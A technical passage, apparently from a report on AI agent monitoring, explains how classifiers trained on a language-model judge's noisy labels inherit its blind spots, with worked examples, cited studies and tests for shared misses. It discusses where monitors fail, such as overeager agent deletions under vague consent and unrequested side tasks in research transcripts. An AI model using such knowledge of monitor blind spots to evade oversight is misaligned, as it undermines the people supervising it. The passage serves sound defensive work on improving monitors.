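Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens under class-dependent noise. Let *h* be the probability that an action is harmful, given what the classifier can see of it. The judge labels it "harmful" either because it is harmful and the judge catches it, or because it is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake. The probability *j* of a "harmful" label is therefore

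j = (1 − FNR)h + FPR(1 − h) = (1 − FNR − FPR)h + FPR

This is the formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to one sort of action instead of the whole stream. With the rates of the running example, it becomes

j = 0.826h + 0.004

A classifier trained on enough of the judge's labels learns *j*, although the developer wants *h*. Its scores run from 0.004 for an action that is certainly harmless to 0.83 for one that is certainly harmful. The scores still rank actions correctly, because *j* rises whenever *h* does.

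The threshold has to change, however. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer wants to flag every action for which *h* is above 0.5, which corresponds to *j* above 0.826 × 0.5 + 0.004 = 0.417. An action with a *j* of 0.45 has a 54% chance of being harmful, but a threshold of 0.5 on *j* would let it through. Most operators would consider a miss worse and want a lower threshold on *h*, which they can convert to a threshold on *j* with the same formula.

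The formula also shows why the judge's 3,996 false alarms may do less damage than you would expect from their number. They account for five out of six "harmful" labels, but under class-dependent noise they are spread evenly over the 999,000 harmless actions. In any large group of harmless actions, only 0.4% are mislabeled, and the classifier learns to score the group at 0.004. Rare commands are more of a problem. If a harmless command appears five times in the training data and the judge flags it once, 20% of its labels are "harmful".

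#### Correcting the loss

The developer can also build the correction into the training. For a given score, write H for the loss if the label were "harmful" and S for the loss if it were "harmless". Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with a mixture of the two:

- for a "harmful" label, [(1 − FPR)H − FNR·S] / (1 − FNR − FPR)
- for a "harmless" label, [(1 − FNR)S − FPR·H] / (1 − FNR − FPR)

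In the running example, the two mixtures are 1.206H − 0.206S and 1.005S − 0.005H. A truly harmful action gets the "harmful" label 83% of the time and the "harmless" label 17%. Averaging the mixtures in those proportions cancels the S terms and leaves exactly H, so over many examples the training behaves as if the labels were correct. Over the day's million labels, the weights on H sum to 1,000, the true number of harmful actions, instead of the 4,826 that the judge flagged.

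A simpler method from the same work keeps the ordinary loss but gives mistakes on "harmful" labels more weight. With the example's error rates, the ratio of the weights is 0.583 to 0.417, or 1.4 to 1, which has the same effect as moving the threshold to 0.417. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) later extended both methods to performance measures other than accuracy, which is useful here because accuracy is not very informative when harm is rare.

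The amount of extra data needed follows the same pattern as for random noise. The error bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − FNR − FPR), which implies that training needs about 1/0.826², or 1.5, times as many examples. Noisy labels do the most harm when the dataset is small. Natarajan and colleagues trained classifiers on 270 heart-disease records with artificially flipped labels. With the corrected loss, accuracy was 83% when the flip rate was 20% in both classes, but 57% when it was 40%, compared with 56% for always guessing the larger class.

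They also tested what happens if the developer gets the error rates wrong. Accuracy mostly stayed close to its earlier level, even when the rates were far off. But the rarer class made up at least 29% of every dataset they used, compared with 0.1% in the running example. When harm is that rare, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the FPR. The corrected loss relies on the same subtraction, so it is probably very sensitive to them too.

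The corrected loss also raises a difficulty for large neural networks. For a "harmful" label, it contains the term −0.206S, and S grows without limit as the score approaches 1. With the usual logarithmic loss, this term is about −1.4 at a score of 0.999. A network that can memorise its training data could therefore keep lowering its total loss by pushing the scores of flagged examples, including the false alarms, ever closer to 1.

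The "forward" method avoids this. The developer treats the network's output as *h*, converts it to *j* with the formula above, and trains the network by comparing *j* with the judge's label. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* describes both methods as converging on the best possible classifier, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Both methods need the judge's error rates. A *symmetric loss* does without them under random noise. For any score, its penalties under the two labels add up to a constant K, so if L is the penalty under the true label, the average penalty under the noisy one is

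(1 − e)L + e(K − L) = (1 − 2e)L + eK

The score that minimises L also minimises this. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) finds many symmetric losses suitable for both classifying and ranking. But the resulting scores can't be converted back into probabilities. That makes these losses a poor choice for a cascade, which needs a measure of how uncertain its low-compute classifier is.

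### Scoring a classifier against the judge's labels

Developers often set aside some of the judge's labels to test the classifier on. The AUC they get can be far below the true one. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the relationship. Let *a* be the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong. Then

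measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

The formula comes from comparing an action that the judge labelled "harmful" with one that it labelled "harmless". If both labels are right, the classifier ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUC. If exactly one is wrong, both actions belong to the same class, and the classifier's ranking matches the labels half the time, by chance. If both are wrong, the classifier gets credit for ranking the actions in the wrong order. Weighting these three cases by their probabilities gives the formula.

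In the running example, *a* is 3,996/4,826, or 0.828, and *b* is only 0.00017. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would therefore measure 0.172 × 0.95 + 0.414, or about 0.58. Even a perfect classifier would measure only 0.59. The effect depends heavily on prevalence, as the same judge with the same FNR and FPR shows:

| Prevalence | Wrong "harmful" labels | Wrong "harmless" labels | Measured AUC, true AUC 0.95 | Measured AUC, perfect classifier |
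|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 14.6% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 32% | 0.17% | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 83% | 0.017% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Testing on equal numbers of flagged and passed actions from the live stream doesn't solve this problem, because the same 83% of the flagged actions would still be false alarms. The classifier with the higher true AUC still has the higher measured AUC, but the gap between classifiers shrinks. True AUCs of 0.95 and 0.99 would be measured as 0.577 and 0.584, and with 4,826 flagged actions each measured figure has a standard error of about 0.004.

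The same property lets a developer train for a high AUC without knowing the judge's error rates. Menon and colleagues tested this by flipping training labels, fitting small neural networks to them and scoring the networks on correct labels. On spam emails, flip rates of 20% for one class and 40% for the other reduced the AUC from 0.975 to 0.951. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.991 to 0.988. Neither test involved agents' actions, and the researchers made the noise depend only on the class.

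Menon and colleagues also estimate the error rates from the classifier's own scores. If some actions are certainly harmful and others certainly harmless, the highest score should be 1 − FNR and the lowest should be the FPR, which are 0.83 and 0.004 in the running example. They warn against using this method with linear models because it needs a flexible model. A linear model with large enough weights can give scores arbitrarily close to 1, however noisy the labels are. The simplest kind of probe is a linear model, so its highest score does not give a reliable estimate of the judge's FNR, and a reference set is a safer source.

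### Errors that depend on the action

All of these corrections assume that the judge is equally likely to miss any harmful action. This is probably untrue of language-model judges, because errors with a common cause are concentrated in the actions that trigger it. In the stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, the FNR differed widely between kinds of action, and Anthropic traced most of the misses it examined in its own tests to misread consent.

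Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 harmful actions in the running example are deletions of a colleague's files after a vague request. The judge misses 150 of these (75%) but only 20 of the other 800 harmful actions (2.5%). Its overall FNR is still 17%, which doesn't show this difference.

A classifier trained on these labels, with plenty of data and the ability to recognise both groups, scores such deletions at 0.25 because the judge labels them "harmful" 25% of the time. That is below the threshold of 0.417, so all 200 get through. The judge misses the other harmful actions too rarely to pull their scores below the threshold, so the classifier catches all 800. Training therefore removes the judge's scattered errors but worsens the concentrated ones, raising the FNR for deletions from 75% to 100%.

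Some theory does cover errors that depend on the action. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that an algorithm which learns to classify the noisy data optimally will also do so for the true labels, if the flip probability depends on the action alone. To see what this requires, let *e* be the flip probability for one particular action, whether it is truly harmful or harmless. Then

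j − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(h − 0.5)

If *e* is below 0.5, then *j* and *h* are on the same side of 0.5 and the classifier reaches the right verdict. The judge in the example meets neither condition. It is wrong about most of the harmful deletions, and it errs mainly in one direction because it accepts weak evidence of consent more often than it rejects strong evidence.

Errors of this kind can also change the order of the scores. A deletion that is certainly harmful scores 0.25, while an action of another kind with a 40% chance of being harmful scores about 0.39, because the judge misses only 2.5% of the other harmful actions. The AUC measured against the judge's labels is then unreliable for choosing between classifiers, since one that makes the judge's mistake may have a higher AUC than one that doesn't.

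If the reference set is large enough to estimate an FNR for each kind of action, the developer can correct each kind separately. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold for the deletions would be (1 − 0.75 + 0.004)/2, or 0.127, so a score of 0.25 would be enough to flag them. The correction stops working as the FNR approaches 100%. If the judge misses every harmful action of some kind, those actions get the same labels as harmless ones, and the classifier can't learn to separate them however the loss is adjusted.

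### Asking the judge for more than one answer

The simplest way to improve the labels is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. This works for errors that vary from run to run. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of being wrong about an action in each run, the majority of five runs is wrong only 6% of the time. But if that chance is 75%, the majority is wrong 90% of the time, so voting makes the judge's verdicts on that action more consistent but less accurate.

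Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, provide some evidence on which case is more common. They prompted GPT-3.5 to sort texts into categories and trained RoBERTa-Base, a small text model, on the labels. The texts included questions, news items, medical abstracts and banking queries, so neither model screened actions. Taking the majority of five answers changed GPT-3.5's accuracy by no more than about 0.3 percentage points on any of the six training sets. On TREC, the question set, GPT-3.5 gave the correct category at least once in 40 answers for only 84% of the questions. Another run evidently wouldn't have corrected most of its errors on that set.

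A small model can be more accurate than the judge that labelled its training data while still inheriting most of the judge's errors. On TREC, GPT-3.5 labelled 71% of the training questions correctly, and a small model trained on those labels was right about 76% of the same questions. Across the six datasets, this plain training improved accuracy by 0.2 to 5 percentage points. On new TREC questions, the small model reached 81% accuracy, compared with 98% for the same model trained on human labels.

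The study's main proposal is to let the judge give several candidate labels when it is unsure. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for all the plausible categories, it gave 1.7 per question on average, and the correct one was among them 89% of the time. Training of the small model starts by treating a question's candidates as equally likely, then shifts weight towards those the model itself predicts. The reasoning is that neural networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. The method raised accuracy on new TREC questions to 88%. Gains on the other five sets were smaller, about 1 to 4 percentage points over plain training on single labels.

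A better judge made more difference than candidate labels did. With GPT-4o as the judge, the score of the strongest single-label method rose from 82% to 94% on TREC, and candidate labels added less than three points more. A developer with a limited budget should probably try a stronger judge before a more elaborate training method.

Candidate labels don't work for a plain yes/no question, because a judge that gives both "harmful" and "harmless" as candidates provides no information. Xia and colleagues consider yes/no tasks easy enough not to need candidate labels, but deciding whether an action is authorised is not easy. A developer could instead ask the judge which policy rules an action might break, with "none" as an option. The candidates would then record what the judge was unsure about. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' actions.

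For yes/no labels, the nearest equivalent is a *soft label*, a number between 0 and 1 such as the share of runs in which the judge flagged the action. If three of five runs flag an action, its label is 0.6, so the classifier doesn't have to treat a borderline case as certain. Soft labels make random errors less harmful, but they don't help when the judge is confidently wrong, such as when no run flags a harmful action and its label is 0.

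### Cleaning labels with a model's own predictions

A model can also help correct the labels it learns from. Martin and Roger took this furthest in the self-labelling experiment mentioned earlier, in which they trained a model from the Qwen3 family on its own reasoned verdicts. Their transcripts show agents doing coding tasks, and in some the agent also carries out a side task that nobody requested. The researchers set up these cases themselves, so they know the true label of each transcript. They trained on two environments and tested on two others.

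After each round, the improved model relabelled the training transcripts. Performance rose in each of the five rounds and ended close to what training on the true labels achieves, in all three ways of answering that the researchers tested. Repeating this works because training the model to answer in a single token also improves the verdicts it reaches by reasoning, so each round starts with better labels.

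Another result suggests that the loop removes errors that vary between attempts. Before any training, the model detected a given side task in some of its eight attempts and missed it in others. After classification training, it detected the task in nearly all of them. Training on many examples averages out this kind of inconsistency. But a side task that the model never detected would get the same wrong label in every round, and an overall performance figure wouldn't show whether such tasks existed. The side tasks were also deliberate, and may be easier to detect than an overeager deletion.

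*Confident learning* uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. The developer splits the data into parts and scores each example with a classifier trained on the other parts, so the classifier can't have memorised that example's label. The developer computes the average score of the examples labelled "harmful". If an example labelled "harmless" scores above that average, the method marks it as a likely miss, and the developer removes it, relabels it or sends it to a person. The method finds false alarms in the same way, with the classes reversed.

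The method assumes class-dependent noise, but it can also catch some concentrated errors. In the deletion example, false alarms dominate the "harmful" labels and pull their average score down to about 0.16. The 150 deletions that the judge missed score 0.25, above that average, so the method would mark their labels as wrong. A kind of action that the judge missed 93% of the time would score about 0.07 and keep its "harmless" labels. These figures assume a classifier that separates harmful from harmless actions perfectly. With a real classifier, the method will also mark some correct labels as wrong, mostly on difficult cases.

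Filtering out doubtful examples removes wrong labels, but it can also remove correct labels on hard cases, and a classifier tested on what remains may do worse on live traffic than in the test. Martin and Roger generated 53,333 conversations between users and a chatbot, each meant to be clearly harmful or clearly harmless. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade the conversations and kept 46,623 of them, or 87%, based on those grades. Xia and colleagues saw only a small benefit from a comparable filter, which added 1.1 percentage points on TREC and 0.3 on the banking queries.

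### Adding human labels and harmful examples

Human labels can correct any kind of error, but only on the actions that people review. In the running example, a team could relabel all 4,826 flagged actions, which is fewer than the 7,000 labels assumed for the reference set. This would remove every false alarm from the training data. With *a* reduced to zero and *b* still at 0.00017, the measured AUC of a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would rise from 0.58 to 0.95, if the misses are spread evenly. The 170 misses would still be in the data, labelled "harmless".

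People can look for those among the actions that the judge passed and the classifier scored highest. In the ideal case, the 150 missed deletions score 0.25 and harmless actions score 0.004, so the deletions come near the top of the list even though they fall below the threshold. People then read only a few hundred actions out of 995,174. This review can't find errors that the judge and the classifier share, which turn up only in samples drawn without regard to either model's verdict or in deliberately written examples.

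On TREC, Xia and colleagues' method with human labels for a random 20% of the training questions did about as well as conventional methods that choose which questions people should label did with 50%. With human labels for half the questions, Xia and colleagues' method matched a model trained on human labels for all of them. However, a random sample of an agent's actions would contain very few harmful ones, so a developer would have to choose more carefully which actions to have labelled.

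When harmful actions are rare, the developer can also add some to the training data. Copying the actions that the judge flagged leaves the share of false alarms at 83%, because the false alarms get copied too. Adding 5,000 harmful actions that people have written and checked would lower it to 41%. The additions can also target a known blind spot. In the example, 50 of the 200 harmful deletions are labeled correctly. Adding 500 verified ones would raise that to 550 of 700, and the classifier would learn to score such deletions at 0.79 instead of 0.25.

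The written examples have to resemble real ones, or the classifier may learn to recognise their writing style but miss real deletions. They should also differ from one another, unlike the harmful calls in the *SilentCall* test, which were all copies.

Enriching the training data also inflates the scores, and the developer has to undo this before reading them as probabilities. With odds defined as the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, the conversion is

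live odds = training odds × (odds of harm in the live stream / odds of harm in the training data)

Suppose half the training examples are harmful, but only 0.1% of live actions are. In training, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an example is harmful are 9 to 1. The overall odds of harm are about 0.001 times as high in live use as in training, so the same score on a live action means odds of about 0.009, or less than a 1% chance of harm.

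## Testing whether the classifier has inherited the judge's blind spots

Training removes a judge's scattered errors, but the classifier learns the consistent ones as rules, as the deletion example showed. This may barely show in the classifier's overall recall.

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful actions in the running example are of type A, which the judge catches 95% of the time, and 200 are of type B, which it catches 35% of the time. The judge then catches 760 type A actions and 70 type B actions, so its recall is still 83%. An ideal classifier, one that learns exactly how often the judge flags each type, scores type A at 0.95 and type B at 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all of type A, including the 40 actions that the judge missed, and none of type B, including the 70 that the judge caught. Its recall is 80%, only three percentage points below the judge's, even though it misses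 every type B action.

A threshold below 0.35 would catch type B if the classifier could separate these actions from harmless ones, but often it can't. If only one in ten of the actions that look like type B is harmful, each action in the group scores 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 0.039. The threshold would have to drop below that, and there would be nine false alarms for each harmful action caught. If the judge caught none of type B, no threshold would help.

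The classifier misses type B actions only because it can tell them apart from type A. A cruder classifier that separates harmful from harmless actions but treats A and B alike would score all the harmful ones at 0.83 and catch all 1,000. A more capable classifier may therefore inherit more of the judge's mistakes. In practice, type B might be actions for which the user's consent is weak, since Anthropic's prompted classifier often misread consent. However, it is only an inference that a classifier trained on its verdicts would do the same.

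### Counting the misses that both models share

To test for inheritance, a developer runs the judge and the classifier on the same harmful actions, using a reference set that people labelled and that played no part in training. Suppose the set contains 200 harmful actions, of which the judge misses 17% and the classifier 20%:

| | Classifier catches | Classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
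| Judge catches | 154 | 12 | 166 |
| Judge misses | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the judge's and the classifier's misses were independent, they would overlap on about 7 of the 200 harmful actions (0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4%). Here they overlap on 28, or 14%. The classifier misses 82% of the harmful actions the judge missed and only 7% of those the judge caught.

Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the misses were independent, the number of shared misses would have a standard deviation of about 2, so 28 is about ten standard deviations above the expected number. The 82% is less certain, with an interval of 66% to 92%, because it comes from 34 actions. With nine judge misses, about as many as in Anthropic's set of 52 overeager actions, seven shared misses would give an interval of 45% to 94%. Nine misses are therefore enough to detect strong inheritance but not to measure it well.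 A developer can add more of the judge's misses to the set without distorting the comparison, because each percentage is calculated from a single row of the table.

Scoring the classifier against the judge's own labels would hide the errors they share. The judge labelled 166 of these actions "harmful" and the classifier catches 154 of them, so its recall would appear to be 93% instead of 80%. The 28 shared misses would count as correct "harmless" verdicts. The six harmful actions that only the classifier caught would count as false alarms, so a classifier that caught all 34 of the judge's misses would look worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distortion in multiple-choice tests. When one model's answers were used as the answer key, weaker models scored higher than they should have and stronger ones scored lower.

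Comparing the two overall FNRs isn't enough either. *Distillation* means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can match its teacher's overall score and still fail on different inputs. Wang cites a test of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed. For a monitor, the right fix depends on whether the judge missed the same actions. Fixing the 12 misses unique to the classifier requires a larger model, more examples or more information, while fixing the 28 shared misses probably requires better labels.

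### Shared misses that have other causes

Two models can miss the same actions even if neither learned from the other, because some actions are hard for any model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows how common this is. It compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three prompted language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models are trained to return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. All five models graded texts such as essays and chatbot replies against written criteria, and none screened actions.

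For each decision model, the researchers took 84 of its most confident errors on graded scales and looked up the language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time and the Decider's 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have done so about half the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many of the errors.

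Shared blind spots are only one possible reason. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable verdicts. Some errors may also be inherited. The Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples, and one of the three language models is related to that model. TypeSafe doesn't disclose what Jev was trained on.

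Rao and Callison-Burch also estimated how much agreement to expect by chance. For each wrong verdict, they measured how often the language model gave that same verdict on other items with the same criterion and the same correct answer. This baseline allows for the fact that two models that are both too harsh will often agree by accident. A developer can similarly calculate the expected joint misses separately for each kind of action. In the worked example, the judge misses 65% of type B and the classifier misses all of it, so the expected joint miss rate is 65%, which matches the observed rate. The excess over the whole set comes entirely from both models doing badly on type B. If an excess remains after such a breakdown, the categories are probably too broad.

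A breakdown shows where the shared misses are but not what caused them. To find the cause, the developer needs to train a second classifier as a control, with the same design and the same actions but with labels from people or an unrelated judge. If the control also misses most of the 34 actions the judge missed, the actions are hard or the classifier lacks information. If it catches most of them, the judge's labels caused the first classifier's misses. The developer can also plant an error in the labels by marking as "harmless" a kind of action that the classifier normally catches, then retrain the classifier and count how many of those actions it misses.

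### A safety classifier distilled from Llama Guard

The closest published case is *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, which tested classifiers that screen users' prompts, not agents' actions. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to recognise harmful text, to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They trained six small classifiers on these labels, then tested Llama Guard and the classifiers on 6,361 other prompts, 600 of them harmless, whose labels did not come from Llama Guard. They did not use a control or count the harmful prompts that both Llama Guard and a classifier missed.

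| | Harmful prompts missed, of 5,761 | Recall | FPR on 600 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 1,520 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 1,683 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 1,319 | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen student's lower FPR amounts to 23 false alarms against 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On prompts not worded to evade detection, the teacher was better at naming the type of harm. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.556, compared with 0.529 for the best student, although these intervals also overlap. The reference labels are also imperfect, because the team derived them from the categories of public benchmarks and didn't check them against human judgement.

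Da Cruz Filho and colleagues write that the teacher's blind spots propagate to the students. This is plausible, but they state it as a limitation and didn't measure it. By their totals, DistilBERT caught 201 more harmful prompts than Llama Guard did, so it must have caught at least 201 of the 1,520 that Llama Guard missed. The two models could still share anywhere from 0 to 1,319 misses. If their misses were independent, they would share about 348.

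DistilBERT's extra recall came with twice as many false alarms, similar to the effect of lowering its threshold. The team had given harmful examples more weight in training, which raises a classifier's scores. When they removed that weighting from another small student's training, its recall fell from 49% to 26%.

The team found two blind spots in Llama Guard's labels. Llama Guard often failed to flag personal data in 1,711 synthetic records, and it labeled some 240 prompts safe even though they came from collections that contain only harmful requests. The team corrected or removed these labels, then trained one small classifier with the changes and one without. Their overall scores differed by no more than chance could explain. But the changes affected less than 3% of the training data, and the comparison has no separate score for personal data, so it wouldn't show whether only one of the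 classifiers had inherited that blind spot.

The teacher and student models all caught only about 14% of harmful advice, which could be a sign that the students inherited the teacher's blind spot. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the definition of the category, since models of very different sizes fail in the same way. However, the students all learned from Llama Guard's labels, so an inherited blind spot would produce the same pattern. Training a control model on human labels could distinguish the two explanations.

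The study's clearest example of an inherited behavior is harmless. Llama Guard assigned two categories to a prompt in only 13 of 25,997 harmful labels from the main training set, and the Qwen student never did so on the test set.

### Experiments that isolate a teacher's errors

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) did use controls in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They trained more than 4,000 models on images, sounds and text, none of them safety classifiers. The students learned partly from the true labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities for each answer. One set of controls started from the same weights as the students but learned only from the true labels. For another set, they replaced the teacher's output with equal probabilities for every answer. They then measured how much more often the students agreed with the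 teacher than the best control did, separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers.

The results depended on how many errors the teacher made on the training data. In one experiment on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the teachers got 99.98% of the training images right. On new images, their students agreed with their wrong answers only about 0.2 percentage points more often than the controls did. Other teachers, trained on randomly altered images, got 84% of the training images right, and agreement with their wrong answers on new images rose by about 12 points. Agreement over all images rose by about 6 points, which implies a rise of only about 3 points for the right answers. In the sound and text experiments too, whenever students copied the teacher substantially, they copied its wrong answers disproportionately.

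Part of this asymmetry is probably a ceiling effect, because a control trained on true labels already agrees with most of the teacher's right answers, which leaves less room for that agreement to rise. The finding is still relevant to judges because, like the second group of teachers, they make errors on the examples the student learns from. Even at the strongest setting, true labels had a weight of 10% in the students' training. A classifier trained only on a judge's labels has no true labels to offset the judge's errors, so it may copy more of them. Mason-Williams and colleagues also report that larger students can copy disproportionately more errors. This fits the worked example, where only a classifier able to tell the types apart inherits the blind spot.

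In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models pick up an error from the models that write their training text. They fine-tuned "teacher" models to write lists of eight items but stop after the seventh about 20% of the time. The "students", which were smaller models, almost never stopped early. After the researchers fine-tuned the students on text that the teachers had written, the students' error rate rose by 19 to 23 percentage points, to about the teachers' rate. This is the part of the study closest to training on a judge's labels, although the models generated text instead of classifying it.

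The researchers also tried a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher assesses every token. Here the outcome depended on the loss. A *forward* loss trains the student towards the choices the teacher would make, and it raised the error rate by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. A *reverse* loss scores the student's own choices by how much likelier the teacher finds them, and it raised the rate by less than 0.05 points. To see why, let *p* be the student's probability of making the error and *q* the teacher's. On average, the two losses move the logarithm of the student's odds in proportion to

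forward: q − p

reverse: p(1 − p)[log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

With *q* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.0007, the forward loss pushes the student toward the error about 50 times as strongly as the reverse loss. Under the reverse loss, a student that rarely makes an error gets little training on it. When Li and colleagues increased the reverse update at that one decision to match the forward update, the students learned the error. Even without this change, the reverse loss often only delayed learning the error. In runs five times as long, three of eight students in one family learned it, and students that already made the error in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their outputs learned it within the original 42 steps.

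A classifier trained on a judge's labels usually has no such delay. With the standard logarithmic loss, each example moves the log-odds in proportion to the label minus the score, which is the same form of update as the forward loss gives. A reverse loss might slow the spread of the judge's errors, but by the same reasoning it would also slow learning about rare kinds of harm that the judge labels correctly.

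*ErrOPD* also shows that a routine check can miss an inherited error. In one model family, the students' output looked almost perfect when the researchers always took the most likely token, because the error was never the most likely choice. It appeared only when they sampled outputs at random. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to a classifier's scores has a similar effect. An error that the judge makes 20% of the time disappears from the verdicts, while one that it makes 65% of the time, as with type B, appears every time. The developer should therefore look at the scores as well as the verdicts, because in the ideal case type B actions still score far above ordinary harmless ones.

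### When a student corrects its teacher

A student model can also outperform the model that labelled its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, with an added loss term that let GPT-4 keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. On language tasks, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. The usual explanation is that a strong model already has concepts that fit most of the labels, and applying those is easier than learning the weak model's mistakes. In the worked example, such a student would treat types A and B as the same sort of harm and flag both.

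*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that gains of this kind rely heavily on complementary knowledge, meaning things the student knows and the weak supervisor doesn't. It also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, which would leave a student able to correct fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

Most runtime monitors have the opposite arrangement, with a strong judge and a small classifier. A text model with 66 million parameters probably encodes too little about consent or ownership to override the judge's labels. A probe is more likely to avoid the judge's errors because it uses the activations of the monitored model, which may be more capable than the judge. This is a conjecture that the joint-miss test can check for a particular probe.

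Higher overall accuracy also does not prove that a student has corrected a blind spot. The student may have removed only scattered errors, or the training method may improve accuracy for other reasons. With the second group of TinyImageNet teachers, the most accurate students were controls that never saw the teacher's output. They reached 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best students that learned from the teacher.

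### Finding labels that don't share the error

The obvious remedy is a second judge from another model family, but it helps less if both judges miss the same actions. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies. This result doesn't carry over directly to yes/no labels, because two judges that are both wrong about a yes/no question always agree. For those labels, the relevant measure is how often both judges are wrong at once.

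Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors. Among ten language-model judges, the average correlation between any two was 0.21. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For ten judges this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. They found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse result for nine judges from seven model families. On questions about how sentences relate to one another, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

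A second judge can still be worthwhile. Suppose that both judges have an FNR of 17% and an FPR of 0.4%, and the developer labels an action "harmful" if either judge flags it. The share of harmful actions that both miss is

FNR² + r × FNR × (1 − FNR)

If the two judges' errors were independent, both would miss 2.9% of harmful actions, or 29 of the day's 1,000. With a correlation of 0.21 they would both miss 59, and with a correlation of 0.4, 85. All of these are well below the 170 that one judge misses alone. But flagging an action when either judge does could almost double the false alarms, to nearly 8,000. Requiring both judges to flag an action would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

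An average correlation can hide a blind spot that both judges share completely. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, panels of judges were nearly unanimous but wrong on several kinds of request. Before paying for a second judge, the developer should run it on the reference actions that the first judge missed. The table above includes 34 of these, and a second judge that catches only five of them won't help much, whatever its overall accuracy. Giving a judge different information may also help more than using a different model. If both judges approve a cancellation because neither has the records of who owns the job, giving those records to one of them removes the shared cause.

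Labels based on outcomes, such as a user restoring a deleted branch or someone filing an incident report, provide evidence of harm that doesn't depend on how any model interpreted the request. This evidence is incomplete because some damage goes unnoticed for months, an unauthorised action may do no damage, and an action the monitor blocked has no outcome. Outcomes are therefore better for finding misses than for showing that an action was harmless.

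People can find misses that every model shares, but they need help deciding where to look. The two judges' disagreements are a good place to start. With a correlation of 0.21, the second judge would flag 111 of the 170 harmful actions that the first one passed, along with up to 4,000 harmless ones. People reading these flagged actions would find about one miss in every 37, compared with one in almost 6,000 if they read at random from all the actions the first judge passed. Both judges would pass the other 59 harmful actions, so people would have to find those using outcomes, random samples or test cases written for kinds of harm that neither judge seems to recognise.

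The developer can add the corrected labels from this search to the training data, but can't then use the same actions to test whether the blind spot is gone, because the classifier may have memorised them. The developer needs new human-labelled examples of the same kind of action to check whether the classifier's false negative rate on them has fallen.

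## Setting the threshold and deciding when to call a stronger model

The right threshold for a trained classifier depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are and on how many flags people can check. When a score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, the developer can also have a stronger model decide.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost M units. If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, letting it through costs *p*M on average and flagging it costs 1 − *p*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

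p > 1/(1 + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and most of the actions just above it will be harmless.

This rule works only if the scores are real probabilities for the live stream, so the developer must first correct for the judge's errors and for any harmful examples added to the training data. A developer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can instead lower the threshold in steps and use the reference set to count what each step catches. In the running example, with M at 100, a step that adds 999 false alarms a day is worth taking if it also catches at least ten more harmful actions a day, which is one percentage point of recall.

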